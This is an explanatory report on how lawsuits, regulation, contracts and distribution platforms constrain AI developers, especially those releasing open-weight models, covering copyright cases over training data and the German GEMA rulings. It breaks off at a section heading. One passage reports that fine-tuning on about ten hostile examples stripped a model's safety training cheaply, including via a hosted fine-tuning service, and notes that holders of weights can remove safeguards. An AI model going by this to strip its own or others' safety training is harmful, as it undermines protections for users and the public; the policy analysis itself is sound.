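# How law, markets and institutions constrain AI developers' training data and safety practices, and how far this reaches open-weight models

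## The levers, and what changes when a model can be downloaded

Large AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound or code. They get their abilities from training, in which software repeatedly adjusts the model using an enormous collection of existing material. Training a capable model is expensive, so most come from a fairly small number of companies, whose choices affect many other people. Authors find their books in the training data. Parents worry about what a chatbot tells a child, and governments worry that a model will help someone break into a computer network.

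A lever is any legal, market or institutional mechanism that can make an AI developer change its conduct, such as suing it, regulating it, refusing to buy from it, or persuading a shop to stop carrying its product. Levers work best on a firm that has money, an address and a running service. Some developers publish their models as files that anyone can download, and the people who then hold copies may have none of these.

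### From data to release

A developer first collects data by copying text, pictures or program code from the web and licensing some more, then removes duplicates and junk. In the next stage, pretraining, a language model starts as a very long list of numbers with arbitrary values. Training software feeds it a fragment of text, has it predict the piece that follows, and shifts the numbers slightly in whatever direction would have improved the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the numbers have values that let the model write, translate or program. These numbers are called weights. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines them as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output. A person with the weights file and some standard software can run the model without the developer.

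Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and decline dangerous requests, and outsiders use it to adapt a model to a language, a trade or an artistic style. It costs far less than pretraining. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) explain in *Open-Access AI* that the weights are enough to fine-tune a model, but rebuilding it requires the original training data, which developers usually keep private. Only the developer can therefore repair a flaw that comes from the data. If a complaint concerns books or photographs in the training data, for example, someone who has downloaded the model cannot retrain it to exclude them.

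A finished model reaches people as either a hosted model or an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on machines that the developer or a partner controls, and users send it requests through a website or an API (a channel for requests from other software). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, whatever its licence says. Most downloads go through a hub, a website where people upload and download models; Hugging Face is the largest. Cloud hosts, which rent out computers, also run open-weight models for customers who lack the hardware. Other people prefer a quantised version, a compressed copy that stores each weight with fewer digits, so it needs less memory but is somewhat less accurate. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio can run a quantised model on a home computer.

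Open source traditionally means publishing a model's code and data as well as its weights, so open weights alone are not enough. The EU AI Act has its own legal definition of open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, asks for.

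### What a lever needs

There are five kinds of lever. Liability to private parties lets an injured person or a rightsholder claim damages. Regulation lets a public authority set duties and fine those who neglect them. Contracts and purchasing let customers, insurers and business partners set conditions for doing business. Control of distribution belongs to whoever runs the hub, cloud host, app store or payment service through which people find, run or pay for a model. Criminal law punishes individuals.

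All five levers need an identifiable party. Most need that party to have assets to pay a judgment, and a court or authority needs jurisdiction over it. Changing the model, as opposed to compensating someone for what it did, also requires someone who can still change the version in use. Suppose a company's chatbot turns out to give working instructions for a poison. If the company hosts the model, it can add a filter in the afternoon, and every user has the safer version by evening. If the weights are public, the company can publish a corrected file, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

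| Kind of lever | How it works on a hosted model | What changes once people hold copies |
|---|---|---|
| Liability to private parties | Damages, or the fear of them, lead the developer to retrain, filter or withdraw the model | The developer can still pay, but cannot alter the copies; a private holder seldom has enough money to be worth suing |
| Regulation | An authority orders a change or fines the provider | The authority can still fine the developer; it has no list of holders, and many live abroad |
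| Contract and purchasing | A customer or insurer sets conditions and walks away if the developer breaks them | A private holder sells nothing and needs no insurer |
| Control of distribution | The developer closes an account; an app store or host drops the service | A hub can delete its page; holders keep their files and can pass them on |
| Criminal law | The service's records can lead police to the user | The law still binds the holder, who needs no assets to be punished, but no service keeps records of the use |

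Releasing a model's weights doesn't make its developer any harder to find. The developer can still lose a lawsuit or a contract, and that prospect can shape what it publishes. But it can no longer correct the copies people have downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". According to NTIA, a developer that releases weights can neither rescind access nor moderate use, and if a hub removes the file, people who already have it can share it by other means. The French company Mistral released one model, Mixtral 8x7b, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could take it down.

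Further fine-tuning can easily remove the safety behaviour that a developer built in by fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which as few as ten hostile training examples undid a model's safety training for under $0.20. The experimenters did this to an open model and also to a hosted OpenAI model, through the company's own fine-tuning service, so the weakness is not limited to open models. A host, though, can screen the training examples that customers send or close the service, while the publisher of a downloadable model can do neither.

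Gomes also assesses four layers of control (hardware, software, institutions and liability) against five threats from open-weight models, and concludes that liability gives commercial actors a reason to behave but does not address non-commercial misuse. This is true of damages but less so of criminal law, which can punish defendants who have no money. Criminal law fails instead because a model running on a private machine leaves few traces.

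NTIA notes that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, so a legal demand to a data centre can reach them even after release, but not small models run on home machines. NTIA and Özcan and colleagues both regard licence terms as hard to enforce, so licences may not close this gap even though they are distributed with the model file.

### Three questions to put to any lever

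Whether a lever works on open-weight models is three separate questions. Does it change the next open release, meaning the developer's training data, its tests or its decision to publish? Does it reach the distribution channel, so that a hub, host, app store or payment company stops supporting the model? Does it reach the held copy, the file already on someone's machine?

A single lever can affect some models or users and not others. A lawsuit over pirated books might persuade a developer to clean its next dataset but leave the model files it has already released unchanged. A hub's ban might make a model hard for new users to find without affecting existing users. A lever that reaches only the next release has more effect over time, because old copies fall behind newer models. But the old copies still work, and for some harmful uses they are good enough.

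### Who holds and alters the copies

Non-enterprise holders are the hardest people to reach with most levers. They are hobbyists, independent researchers, volunteer groups and other private individuals with a copy of the weights and no business to lose. Nobody has counted them, and the best available evidence is the traffic on Hugging Face. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's autumn survey, the hub holds more than 3 million public models and gained about 2 million new repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026.

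*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the hub's own logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removes more than half of the models but only 2.4% of the traffic. Among the remaining models, those made by unaffiliated individuals rose from about 17% of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 39% in 2025, while those made by companies fell from about 70% to 37%. Models made by volunteer community groups rose from nothing to nearly 10%. These shares show who made the models, not who downloaded them, so a bank's download of a hobbyist's model counts towards the share for individuals.

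Download totals are also imprecise for other reasons. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the same ecosystem, notes that bots, automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate the counts, especially for small models, while a firm that downloads a model once and serves it to many customers adds only one download. The totals also exclude copies downloaded from other hubs, such as ModelScope.

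Much of the private activity consists of changing models that companies have released. A derivative may be a fine-tuned or quantised version, a merger of several models, or an adapter (a small add-on file that alters a model's behaviour without replacing it). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped these family relations across 1.86 million models. One IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants, many from independent developers. The largest family is Qwen, the open-weight series from the Chinese company Alibaba, with more than 170,000 derivatives according to 凤凰网. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer report, says 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day through the first seven months of 2026. A court order or a regulator's decision about an original model does not by itself remove thousands of descendants from other people's accounts.

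Some groups act as repackagers between the companies and the hobbyists, taking new releases and publishing quantised or otherwise convenient versions on the hub. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, account for over 22% of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. Repackagers may be easier to reach than the people they supply, because they have public accounts and depend on a platform.

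Most private holders work with small models. The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had only 406 million, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Longpre and colleagues attribute the high average to a minority of well-equipped users.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are months behind the best hosted ones, so the loss of control matters more than it would if they were years behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a common index that combines several tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The Kimi gap was 64 days when the model's weights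 were released on 4 November, and it widens each day until a better open model appears. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true gap longer.

The gap between open models and the frontier looks wider in cybersecurity, where misuse worries governments most. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, put the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put two slightly older models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A model half a year behind is still a capable tool. Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3 turned published security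 fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users.

Someone running an open model at home is further behind than these figures suggest, because the leading open models are too big to run there. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up for it uses 64 or more specialised chips. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A safeguard that a closed developer adopts under pressure can therefore be avoided once an open model can do what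 the closed one does, which at present takes some months for a company or state with its own data centre and perhaps a year for a hobbyist.

### What open release is good for

It does not follow that every lever should reach every copy. NTIA lists the main benefits claimed for open weights: they let people with few resources take part in research and development, they loosen the hold of a few large companies on the market, and they allow a hospital or a bank to use a model without sending its records to anyone else. Mozilla, which openly advocates for such models, cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market; East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal; and a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its data and code. Gomes argues that open weights benefit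 poorer countries, since only 39 countries host public cloud regions and a state that cannot train a model can still download and adapt one.

Supporters also claim that openness makes models safer because outsiders can search them for faults. Nobel and colleagues partly agree. Independent researchers can test an open model freely, but without the training data they often cannot tell why a fault arose, and the same access helps people who want to remove the safeguards. Running a model locally protects a patient's records, but it also hides anyone who uses the model to make abusive images.

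Governments have not settled how to balance these considerations. NTIA concluded in 2024 that there was not enough evidence to restrict open weights or to rule out restricting them in future, and it advised the US government to keep monitoring them. Gomes argues that restriction without a supervised alternative would push people towards smuggled hardware, foreign providers and informal copies, where oversight is even weaker. His evidence comes largely from export controls on chips, which are physical goods with a supply chain, so it is better evidence that people evade restrictions than of what would happen if publishing weights were limited.

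## The Anthropic book settlement and US copyright suits over training data

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, and training a language model on a book requires copying it. US lawsuits over this copying are usually about fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission. A judge considers why the defendant copied, what kind of work it was, how much the defendant took, and whether the copying harms the owner's market. Uses that serve a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, are the most likely to qualify.

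US law lets a rightsholder who wins an infringement suit collect damages without proving a loss. The damages range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate, according to Infobae's news report *Un juez obligó a Meta a revelar qué ejecutivos aprobaron piratear libros* (2026). A developer that has copied a whole library can therefore face a very large total.

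### The case against Anthropic

In August 2024 three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror. Thubron reports in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* that the company also bought printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and destroyed the paper.

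In June 2025, before any trial, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each kind of copying. According to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), he held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use because it was transformative, and that scanning purchased books into a research library was also fair use. He rejected the fair use defence for the pirated copies, which Anthropic had downloaded and kept in a general-purpose library, and left that claim to a jury.

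On this reasoning, a developer must pay for a copy of a book but not for permission to train on it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025), Alsup later remarked that Anthropic could have bought hard copies for as little as $1 each. Authors would receive nothing from those sales if the copies were second-hand.

In July 2025 Alsup certified a class, so the three authors could sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The class covered only books from the two pirate collections that had a standard identifying number and were registered promptly with the US Copyright Office. Applying those conditions and removing duplicates reduced seven million files to 482,460 works.

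| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | $362 million | Legal minimum for ordinary infringement |
| $3,000 | $1.45 billion | Approximate settlement payment |
| $30,000 | $14.5 billion | Maximum for infringement that is not deliberate |
| $150,000 | $72.4 billion | Maximum for deliberate infringement |

Anthropic complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle and of possible damages upwards of $1 trillion, which is roughly what seven million files would cost at $150,000 each. The class list reduced the maximum to $72.4 billion, 48 times the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay. If the jury could have chosen only the lowest or the highest award, a 1.6% chance of the highest would have made the expected award $1.5 billion. A real jury could have chosen any amount in between, and a judge might have cut an extreme award, but Alsup had already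 rejected the main defence and the trial was only months away.

The authors also had reasons to settle. Their lawyer, Justin Nelson, told Judge Alsup that they risked receiving nothing at trial, that appeals could last for years, and that the judge could still dissolve the class.

The two sides settled in August 2025. Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval that September and has since retired; Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The first payments, about 70% of each award, were scheduled for the week of 23 November, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores* (2026) says the novelist Courtney Milan reported receiving her payment. Anthropic's stock market flotation that month raised about $93.5 billion, more than sixty times the cost of the settlement.

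### What Anthropic had to change

Besides paying, Anthropic must destroy the files it took from the two pirate collections and every copy made from them, except any it must legally keep as evidence. It does not have to delete or retrain any model. Rightsholders and regulators have asked for models to be destroyed in other disputes, but here Alsup had already found the training itself lawful.

The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that, in return, authors released only claims about Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over what Claude writes, over anything Anthropic does later, and over books missing from the list. They also did not give the company a licence to train on their work in future. Owners of 1,802 works opted out, and some of them have sued separately.

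Anthropic also represented that no part of either pirate collection was in the training data of its commercially released models. Some press reports contradict this. Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) describes the payment as following the use of pirated copies to train Claude, and Farrell (2026), in *Anthropic literary piracy settlement finalized*, writes that the company pirated one novelist's book for that purpose. Neither report gives evidence for this claim. However, Anthropic's statement covers only those two collections and its commercial releases, which leaves out experimental models and any other pirated source.

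The suit probably did not cause Anthropic's switch to printed books, because the company had set out to buy them in early 2024, months before the authors sued. The settlement did put a price on downloading pirated copies instead. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review now advise developers to record where each dataset came from and to check whether their download software also uploads.

### Meta and the downloadable Llama

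Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so its case bears more directly on open release. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued the company in 2023. According to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, Meta tried to license books from publishers, found it harder than expected, and turned to pirate libraries instead.

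In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on its use of books to train Llama. He considered three ways the model might harm the market for the authors' books. First, it might reproduce them, but Llama did not output a meaningful amount of their text. Second, Meta's copying might cost authors licence fees, but he held that they have no right to monopolise the market for training licences. Third, the model might flood the market with competing books that don't copy anyone's words, which is known as market dilution. Chhabria took this idea seriously, but the authors had offered no useful evidence for it.

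In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026), the judge later wrote that Meta had won because the authors' lawyers failed to gather evidence of market harm, not because copying books for training "actually is fair use". The ruling for Meta binds only the thirteen authors who sued, so others can bring the same claim with better evidence.

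Chhabria considered Meta's use commercial even though the company gave Llama away, because it expected large profits from the model. Open release could matter more when courts consider a model's output. Meta had trained Llama further to stop it from reproducing long passages, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model again and might remove that safeguard. Evidence that the published model does not reproduce books is therefore weak evidence about altered versions, though an altered version could reproduce a book only if the original model had memorised it.

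The remaining claims concern BitTorrent, which normally uploads pieces of a file to strangers while the user downloads the rest. The authors say that by uploading, Meta distributed their books and helped others infringe. They say Meta downloaded 116.3 terabytes from LibGen and another pirate library, Anna's Archive, between 2022 and 2024. Meta replies that uploading was an inherent part of the protocol and served the same fair purpose as the training. But Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* reports that a Meta engineer had written a script to prevent some of the uploading, which suggests that the company had a choice.

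In October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone involved in deciding to use the pirate libraries. Meta's witness had testified that the company had no BitTorrent policy until 2025, according to PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026). The authors suing Meta had added their claim about uploading in November 2024, so the lawsuit may have prompted the policy, though the timing alone cannot prove it. Even a heavy defeat for Meta on these claims would concern how it obtained the books, and would leave the Llama files on other people's computers unchanged.

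### Rulings that point in different directions

The Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, using Westlaw's headnotes (editors' summaries of points of law) to frame the questions. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* on 29 September, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that this was not fair use. ROSS wanted the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw and meant to replace Westlaw. It could have used the court opinions, which are free to copy.

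ROSS's program found passages in existing opinions and wrote nothing new, and the court distinguished it from generative AI, so the ruling does not decide the chatbot cases. Its treatment of licensing may still influence them. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains that the court counted damage to a growing market for headnotes as training data, whereas Chhabria had refused to count lost training fees. Many AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, in the Third Circuit, so rightsholders can sue them there.

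Thomson Reuters' suit stopped ROSS's product more than five years before the appeals court found the product unlawful. The company closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the litigation, so the ruling could not affect its operations.

The largest undecided case is against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Authors Guild and *The New York Times* sued separately in 2023, and in April 2025 the courts combined a dozen similar suits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). News publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If every one qualified for statutory damages, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. Both sides have asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and the written arguments were complete in November 2026.

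The US government has taken OpenAI's side on training. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' notes, the government filed a brief asking Stein to treat training as highly transformative and to consider any copied output separately. It also rejected market dilution, the theory that Chhabria thought might win such cases. If Stein agrees, authors will lose what may be their best argument against training. The brief does not bind him, and it departs from a 2025 report in which the Copyright Office said that copying pirated works to make competing content is unlikely to be fair use.

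On 4 December 2026, the Second Circuit allowed another kind of claim over training data when it revived a suit against OpenAI by two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet. The sites sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids removing authors' names and copyright notices in certain circumstances, rather than for copying. According to Infobae's *Un tribunal de apelaciones reactivó la demanda de dos medios contra OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI used two programs that stripped bylines and notices from articles and saved the main text for training. A lower court had found no real harm. The appeals court held, by two votes to one, that making the unauthorised copy was harm enough, even if nobody outside the company saw it.

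The sites must still prove that OpenAI removed the information on purpose and knew, or had reason to know, that this would help infringement. They seek at least $2,500 per violation and allege thousands of violations. The claim appeals to publishers because most courts do not require the work to be registered first, and few news sites register every article. Stripping pages down to their main text is an ordinary step in preparing training data, so small open developers who do it could face the same allegation. They could avoid it by keeping the byline attached to each text.

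### Who can pay for data

The suits have given developers a reason to buy licences from publishers, since a licence removes a possible plaintiff as well as providing reliable access to material. OpenAI signed a deal with the Associated Press in 2023 and another with News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, in 2024. The press valued the News Corp deal at more than $250 million over five years. The book publisher HarperCollins offered its authors half of a $5,000 fee for a three-year training licence on each title. At $5,000 a title, licensing the books in the Anthropic settlement would cost about $2.4 billion. Meta's licence from the broadcaster Fox became public in the October order, but the price was kept secret.

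Each licensing deal gives the next plaintiff evidence that a market exists. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the OpenAI litigation, the law professor Sag (2026) objects that a licence bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit does not establish a broader market, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. His second point is hard to dismiss for web pages, because nobody could contact their millions of owners, but it is weaker for books. The administrators of the Anthropic settlement reached rightsholders for 99.5% of the listed works, though this took months and the list already excluded unregistered books.

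Website owners can also refuse access, usually through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors, or crawlers, should not visit. A 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues found that within a year websites had closed off more than a quarter of the best-maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a way to charge the crawlers for access.

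The file is a request that a crawler can ignore, but it may gain legal force through the OpenAI cases. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that sites which did not opt out gave its page-reading tool an implied licence. If Judge Stein accepts that, a publisher who forgets to block the tool will have consented to it. Blocking also favours developers who collected early, because it stops later crawls but leaves existing collections intact.

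The government warns in its brief that court-imposed licensing would concentrate the market among companies able to absorb the cost. The administration wants American developers to win, but the costs involved support its warning. Anthropic can afford a $1.5 billion settlement, while a university or a volunteer group can afford neither that nor the licences, and a group that gives its model away has no sales to cover the expense. Developers based abroad may avoid the cost if US judgments are hard to enforce against them. Large publishers would benefit along with large developers, because licensing one big catalogue is simpler than licensing ten thousand novels separately.

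This does not mean that training data should be free. Chhabria rejected Meta's claim that requiring payment would harm the public interest, and the Copyright Office has suggested collective licensing where individual deals fail. This could help small developers if the price varied with their income. Alsup's approach is even cheaper for them, since a laboratory could buy a modest library second-hand, but it leaves authors with almost nothing.

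### Books3 and the limits of a takedown

Books3 was a file containing the plain text of 196,640 books from a pirate site. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, published it in 2020 so that small developers could have training data comparable to OpenAI's. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, included it in the Pile, a larger free dataset. Anthropic downloaded a copy in 2021, and Meta listed Books3 among the sources for its first LLaMA model in early 2023.

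In August 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, persuaded the website hosting the Books3 file to remove it. Hugging Face later disabled access through its own hub. These takedowns removed Books3 from the obvious places, but the compressed file was only about 37 gigabytes, and copies kept circulating through BitTorrent. Developers who already had the file kept it. People also kept their copies of LLaMA, which had leaked within days of Meta's restricted release, and removing the dataset could not change the model's weights.

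In the Anthropic case, Alsup declined to certify a class for Books3 because its file names did not identify the books well enough. An author whose book appeared only in Books3 therefore received nothing from the settlement.

The affair did affect what open developers published next. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, along with two small models trained on it that performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. These models are evidence that training on such text is possible, but weaker evidence that it is competitive, because they trail today's best models by years. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's director, wrote at the time that lawsuits had hardly changed where companies get their data but had made them much more secretive about it. Developers that don't name their sources are harder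 to sue, whereas authors could identify Books3 as a source of LLaMA because Meta had named it.

### Does downloading Llama infringe anyone's copyright?

None of the suits described here targets a person who merely downloaded Llama. A downloader copies weights that Meta has licensed to them. The authors are suing because Meta copied their books earlier, and the downloader had no part in that.

An author would have a claim against the downloader only if the weights themselves counted as a copy or adaptation of the book, the question at issue in Getty v Stability AI in Britain and GEMA in Germany. In November 2023 Chhabria rejected as nonsensical the plaintiffs' argument that LLaMA was itself an unlawful adaptation. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026), the only remaining claim was for copying books to train the model. His order does not bind other judges, who might see different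 evidence of memorisation.

If a US court found that a model's weights contained a whole novel, downloading them could be infringement even by someone who didn't know the novel was there. The downloader could plead fair use, and a court can reduce the minimum award to $200 per work for a person who had no reason to suspect infringement. Rightsholders have sued individuals before. American record companies pursued about 35,000 people for sharing music between 2003 and 2008, then abandoned the campaign. They identified people by monitoring public file-sharing networks, but a download from a model hub is visible mainly to the hub's operator.

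Suing the hub would also be difficult. In Cox v. Sony (2026) the Supreme Court held that a company is not liable just for providing a service that it knows some customers will use to infringe. According to Baker Botts' *A Crack In The Door That Cox Communications Slammed Shut* (2026), the company is liable only if it encourages infringement or offers something with no substantial lawful use, although lower courts disagree about how far the rule extends. A general-purpose language model has many lawful uses. A hub that hosts pirated books is in a weaker position, and to keep its legal protection it usually removes them when a rightsholder complains.

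Someone who holds an open-weight model privately takes on more risk by doing more than downloading it. Anyone who fine-tunes Llama on pirated novels has copied the novels, as Anthropic did, and anyone who downloads Books3 by BitTorrent may also be distributing it. Fair use might excuse the training but, on Alsup's reasoning, not keeping a pirated library afterwards. A rightsholder could sue over the copying or the distribution, but would first have to find out what was on a private computer.

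## Getty v Stability AI and the GEMA cases on whether a model is itself a copy

Most of the American suits concern what a developer did before it released its model. Courts in Britain and Germany have also had to consider whether the finished weights are themselves a copy. If the weights contain a protected song or novel, anyone who copies them copies that work too. With an open-weight model, that could include the hub that hosts it, anyone who repackages it and every user.

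English and German courts have reached different results, partly because the claimants argued different cases. Getty Images accepted that Stability AI's model contained none of its photographs, while GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, argued that the models in its cases contained its members' songs.

### Getty's argument from section 27

Getty, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. Stability did not deny copying Getty's photographs to train it. But UK copyright law applies only to acts in the UK, and Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* reports that Stability's witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training took place on servers abroad. Getty dropped its claim over the training at the end of the trial. It also dropped its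 claim over the pictures users generated, after Stability agreed to block the disputed prompts. Stability could block them only on its own service.

The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in unlawful copies, whoever made them. Section 22 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 deals with importing such copies, and section 23 with possessing, selling or distributing them. Both require an "article" that is an "infringing copy", and a defendant who knows or has reason to believe that it is one. Under section 27, an article from abroad, such as a pirated CD, qualifies if someone imports it, or proposes to, and making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

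Getty argued that the weights were an article and entered Britain when people there downloaded them. Stability had to copy Getty's photographs into a training set to make the weights. That copying would have infringed copyright if done in Britain, so on Getty's reading the weights were an infringing copy even if they contained no photographs.

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, decided by the High Court on 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an "article" can be intangible, so a model can be an article. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, she also accepted that a download can be an import. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that a model that has never stored the photographs isn't a copy, however much copying went into making it.

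If a historian abroad photocopied books without permission, used them to write an original history and shipped it to Britain, the history might be an infringing copy on Getty's reading. A British shop that knew about the photocopies could then be liable for selling it. Getty replies that only the way an article was made matters under section 27, and that the judge added a requirement Parliament left out. The policy case for Getty is stronger than the historian example suggests. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI* notes that most generative models are trained outside the UK and brought in once they are finished. If section 27 doesn't apply to them, a developer can avoid UK copyright law by training its models abroad.

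The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, calling the point "novel and important", and Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal was still pending on 23 November, when Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) discussed it. Slaughter and May point out that even if Getty wins on the definition, the court would have to decide whether making Stable Diffusion in Britain would have infringed, which means ruling on whether the training was lawful. Stability could also win by persuading the court that an article must be a physical object.

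### The download and the website

Popple and Acton, lawyers at Taylor Wessing, point out that Getty's argument, if it succeeded, would probably apply to the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion but not the hosted one, although both come from the same training. People in Britain who use the model through a website send their prompts to servers outside the country, so the weights enter the UK only when someone downloads them.

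Stability could then avoid further liability by ending downloads in Britain while keeping its website, without paying any photographers. Other developers would have a reason to keep future models closed or to exclude Britain from open releases. A hub that kept offering the file to British users would risk liability for distributing it once it had reason to believe the file was an infringing copy. Blocking British visitors would reduce that risk, though users could get round the block or download the file elsewhere.

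Few rightsholders could afford to bring such a case. Slaughter and May put Getty's spending at around £7 million, and Popple and Acton report that Getty must also pay 69.4% of Stability's costs. Getty won only a limited finding that older versions of Stable Diffusion had infringed its trade marks.

### Songs inside the weights

In GEMA's first case, against OpenAI, a Munich court found in November 2025 that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the models, and held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the output.

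On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, an American company whose hosted service generates songs (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). The case concerned five songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and the chorus of a sixth, "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original words, the title and a broad style such as "70s, Disco", but nothing about the tune. They sent between 4 and 176 identical requests for each song, 338 in all, and gave the court one result per song. The judges played the recordings in court, compared the scores, and found the originals recognisable in all six results.

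Suno argued that the lyrics had led the model to the tune. The court disagreed, because the same words fit many melodies, speeds and chord sequences. It also found the matches too long and close to be chance, and both sides agreed that the songs had been in the training data. The court concluded that the weights contained parts of the songs themselves as well as general patterns.

In law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can let people perceive it, directly or through a device. An MP3 file is a copy even though it discards much of the recording, and so are JPEG files that scatter a picture's information throughout the file. The court reasoned that a song spread over many weights is no different, so GEMA did not have to show which weights held it. Suno objected that its model was too small to store even 1% of the training data. The judges found this irrelevant because GEMA claimed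 only that the model had stored the six pieces at issue.

The court also held that a work counts as copied even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. The judgment concerned Suno's hosted service, but this reasoning fits open-weight models even better, because anyone who downloads one has that access and Suno's customers don't.

GEMA chose the clearest result for each song from as many as 176 attempts, which makes the model look like a more reliable copier than it was. This hardly undermines the finding of memorisation, because a model that had kept nothing of a song would not reproduce its melody, harmony and structure in 176 tries. But the court refused Suno's request for an independent expert, so there was no neutral measurement of how much of each song the weights contained. GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand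 failed, because the judges held that a user who may need 176 tries cannot get a song at a time of their choosing. The judges relied instead on a broader right to communicate a work to the public. A downloader can fetch a weights file at any time, so the claim that failed against Suno might succeed where a model's weights can be downloaded.

### The defences that failed

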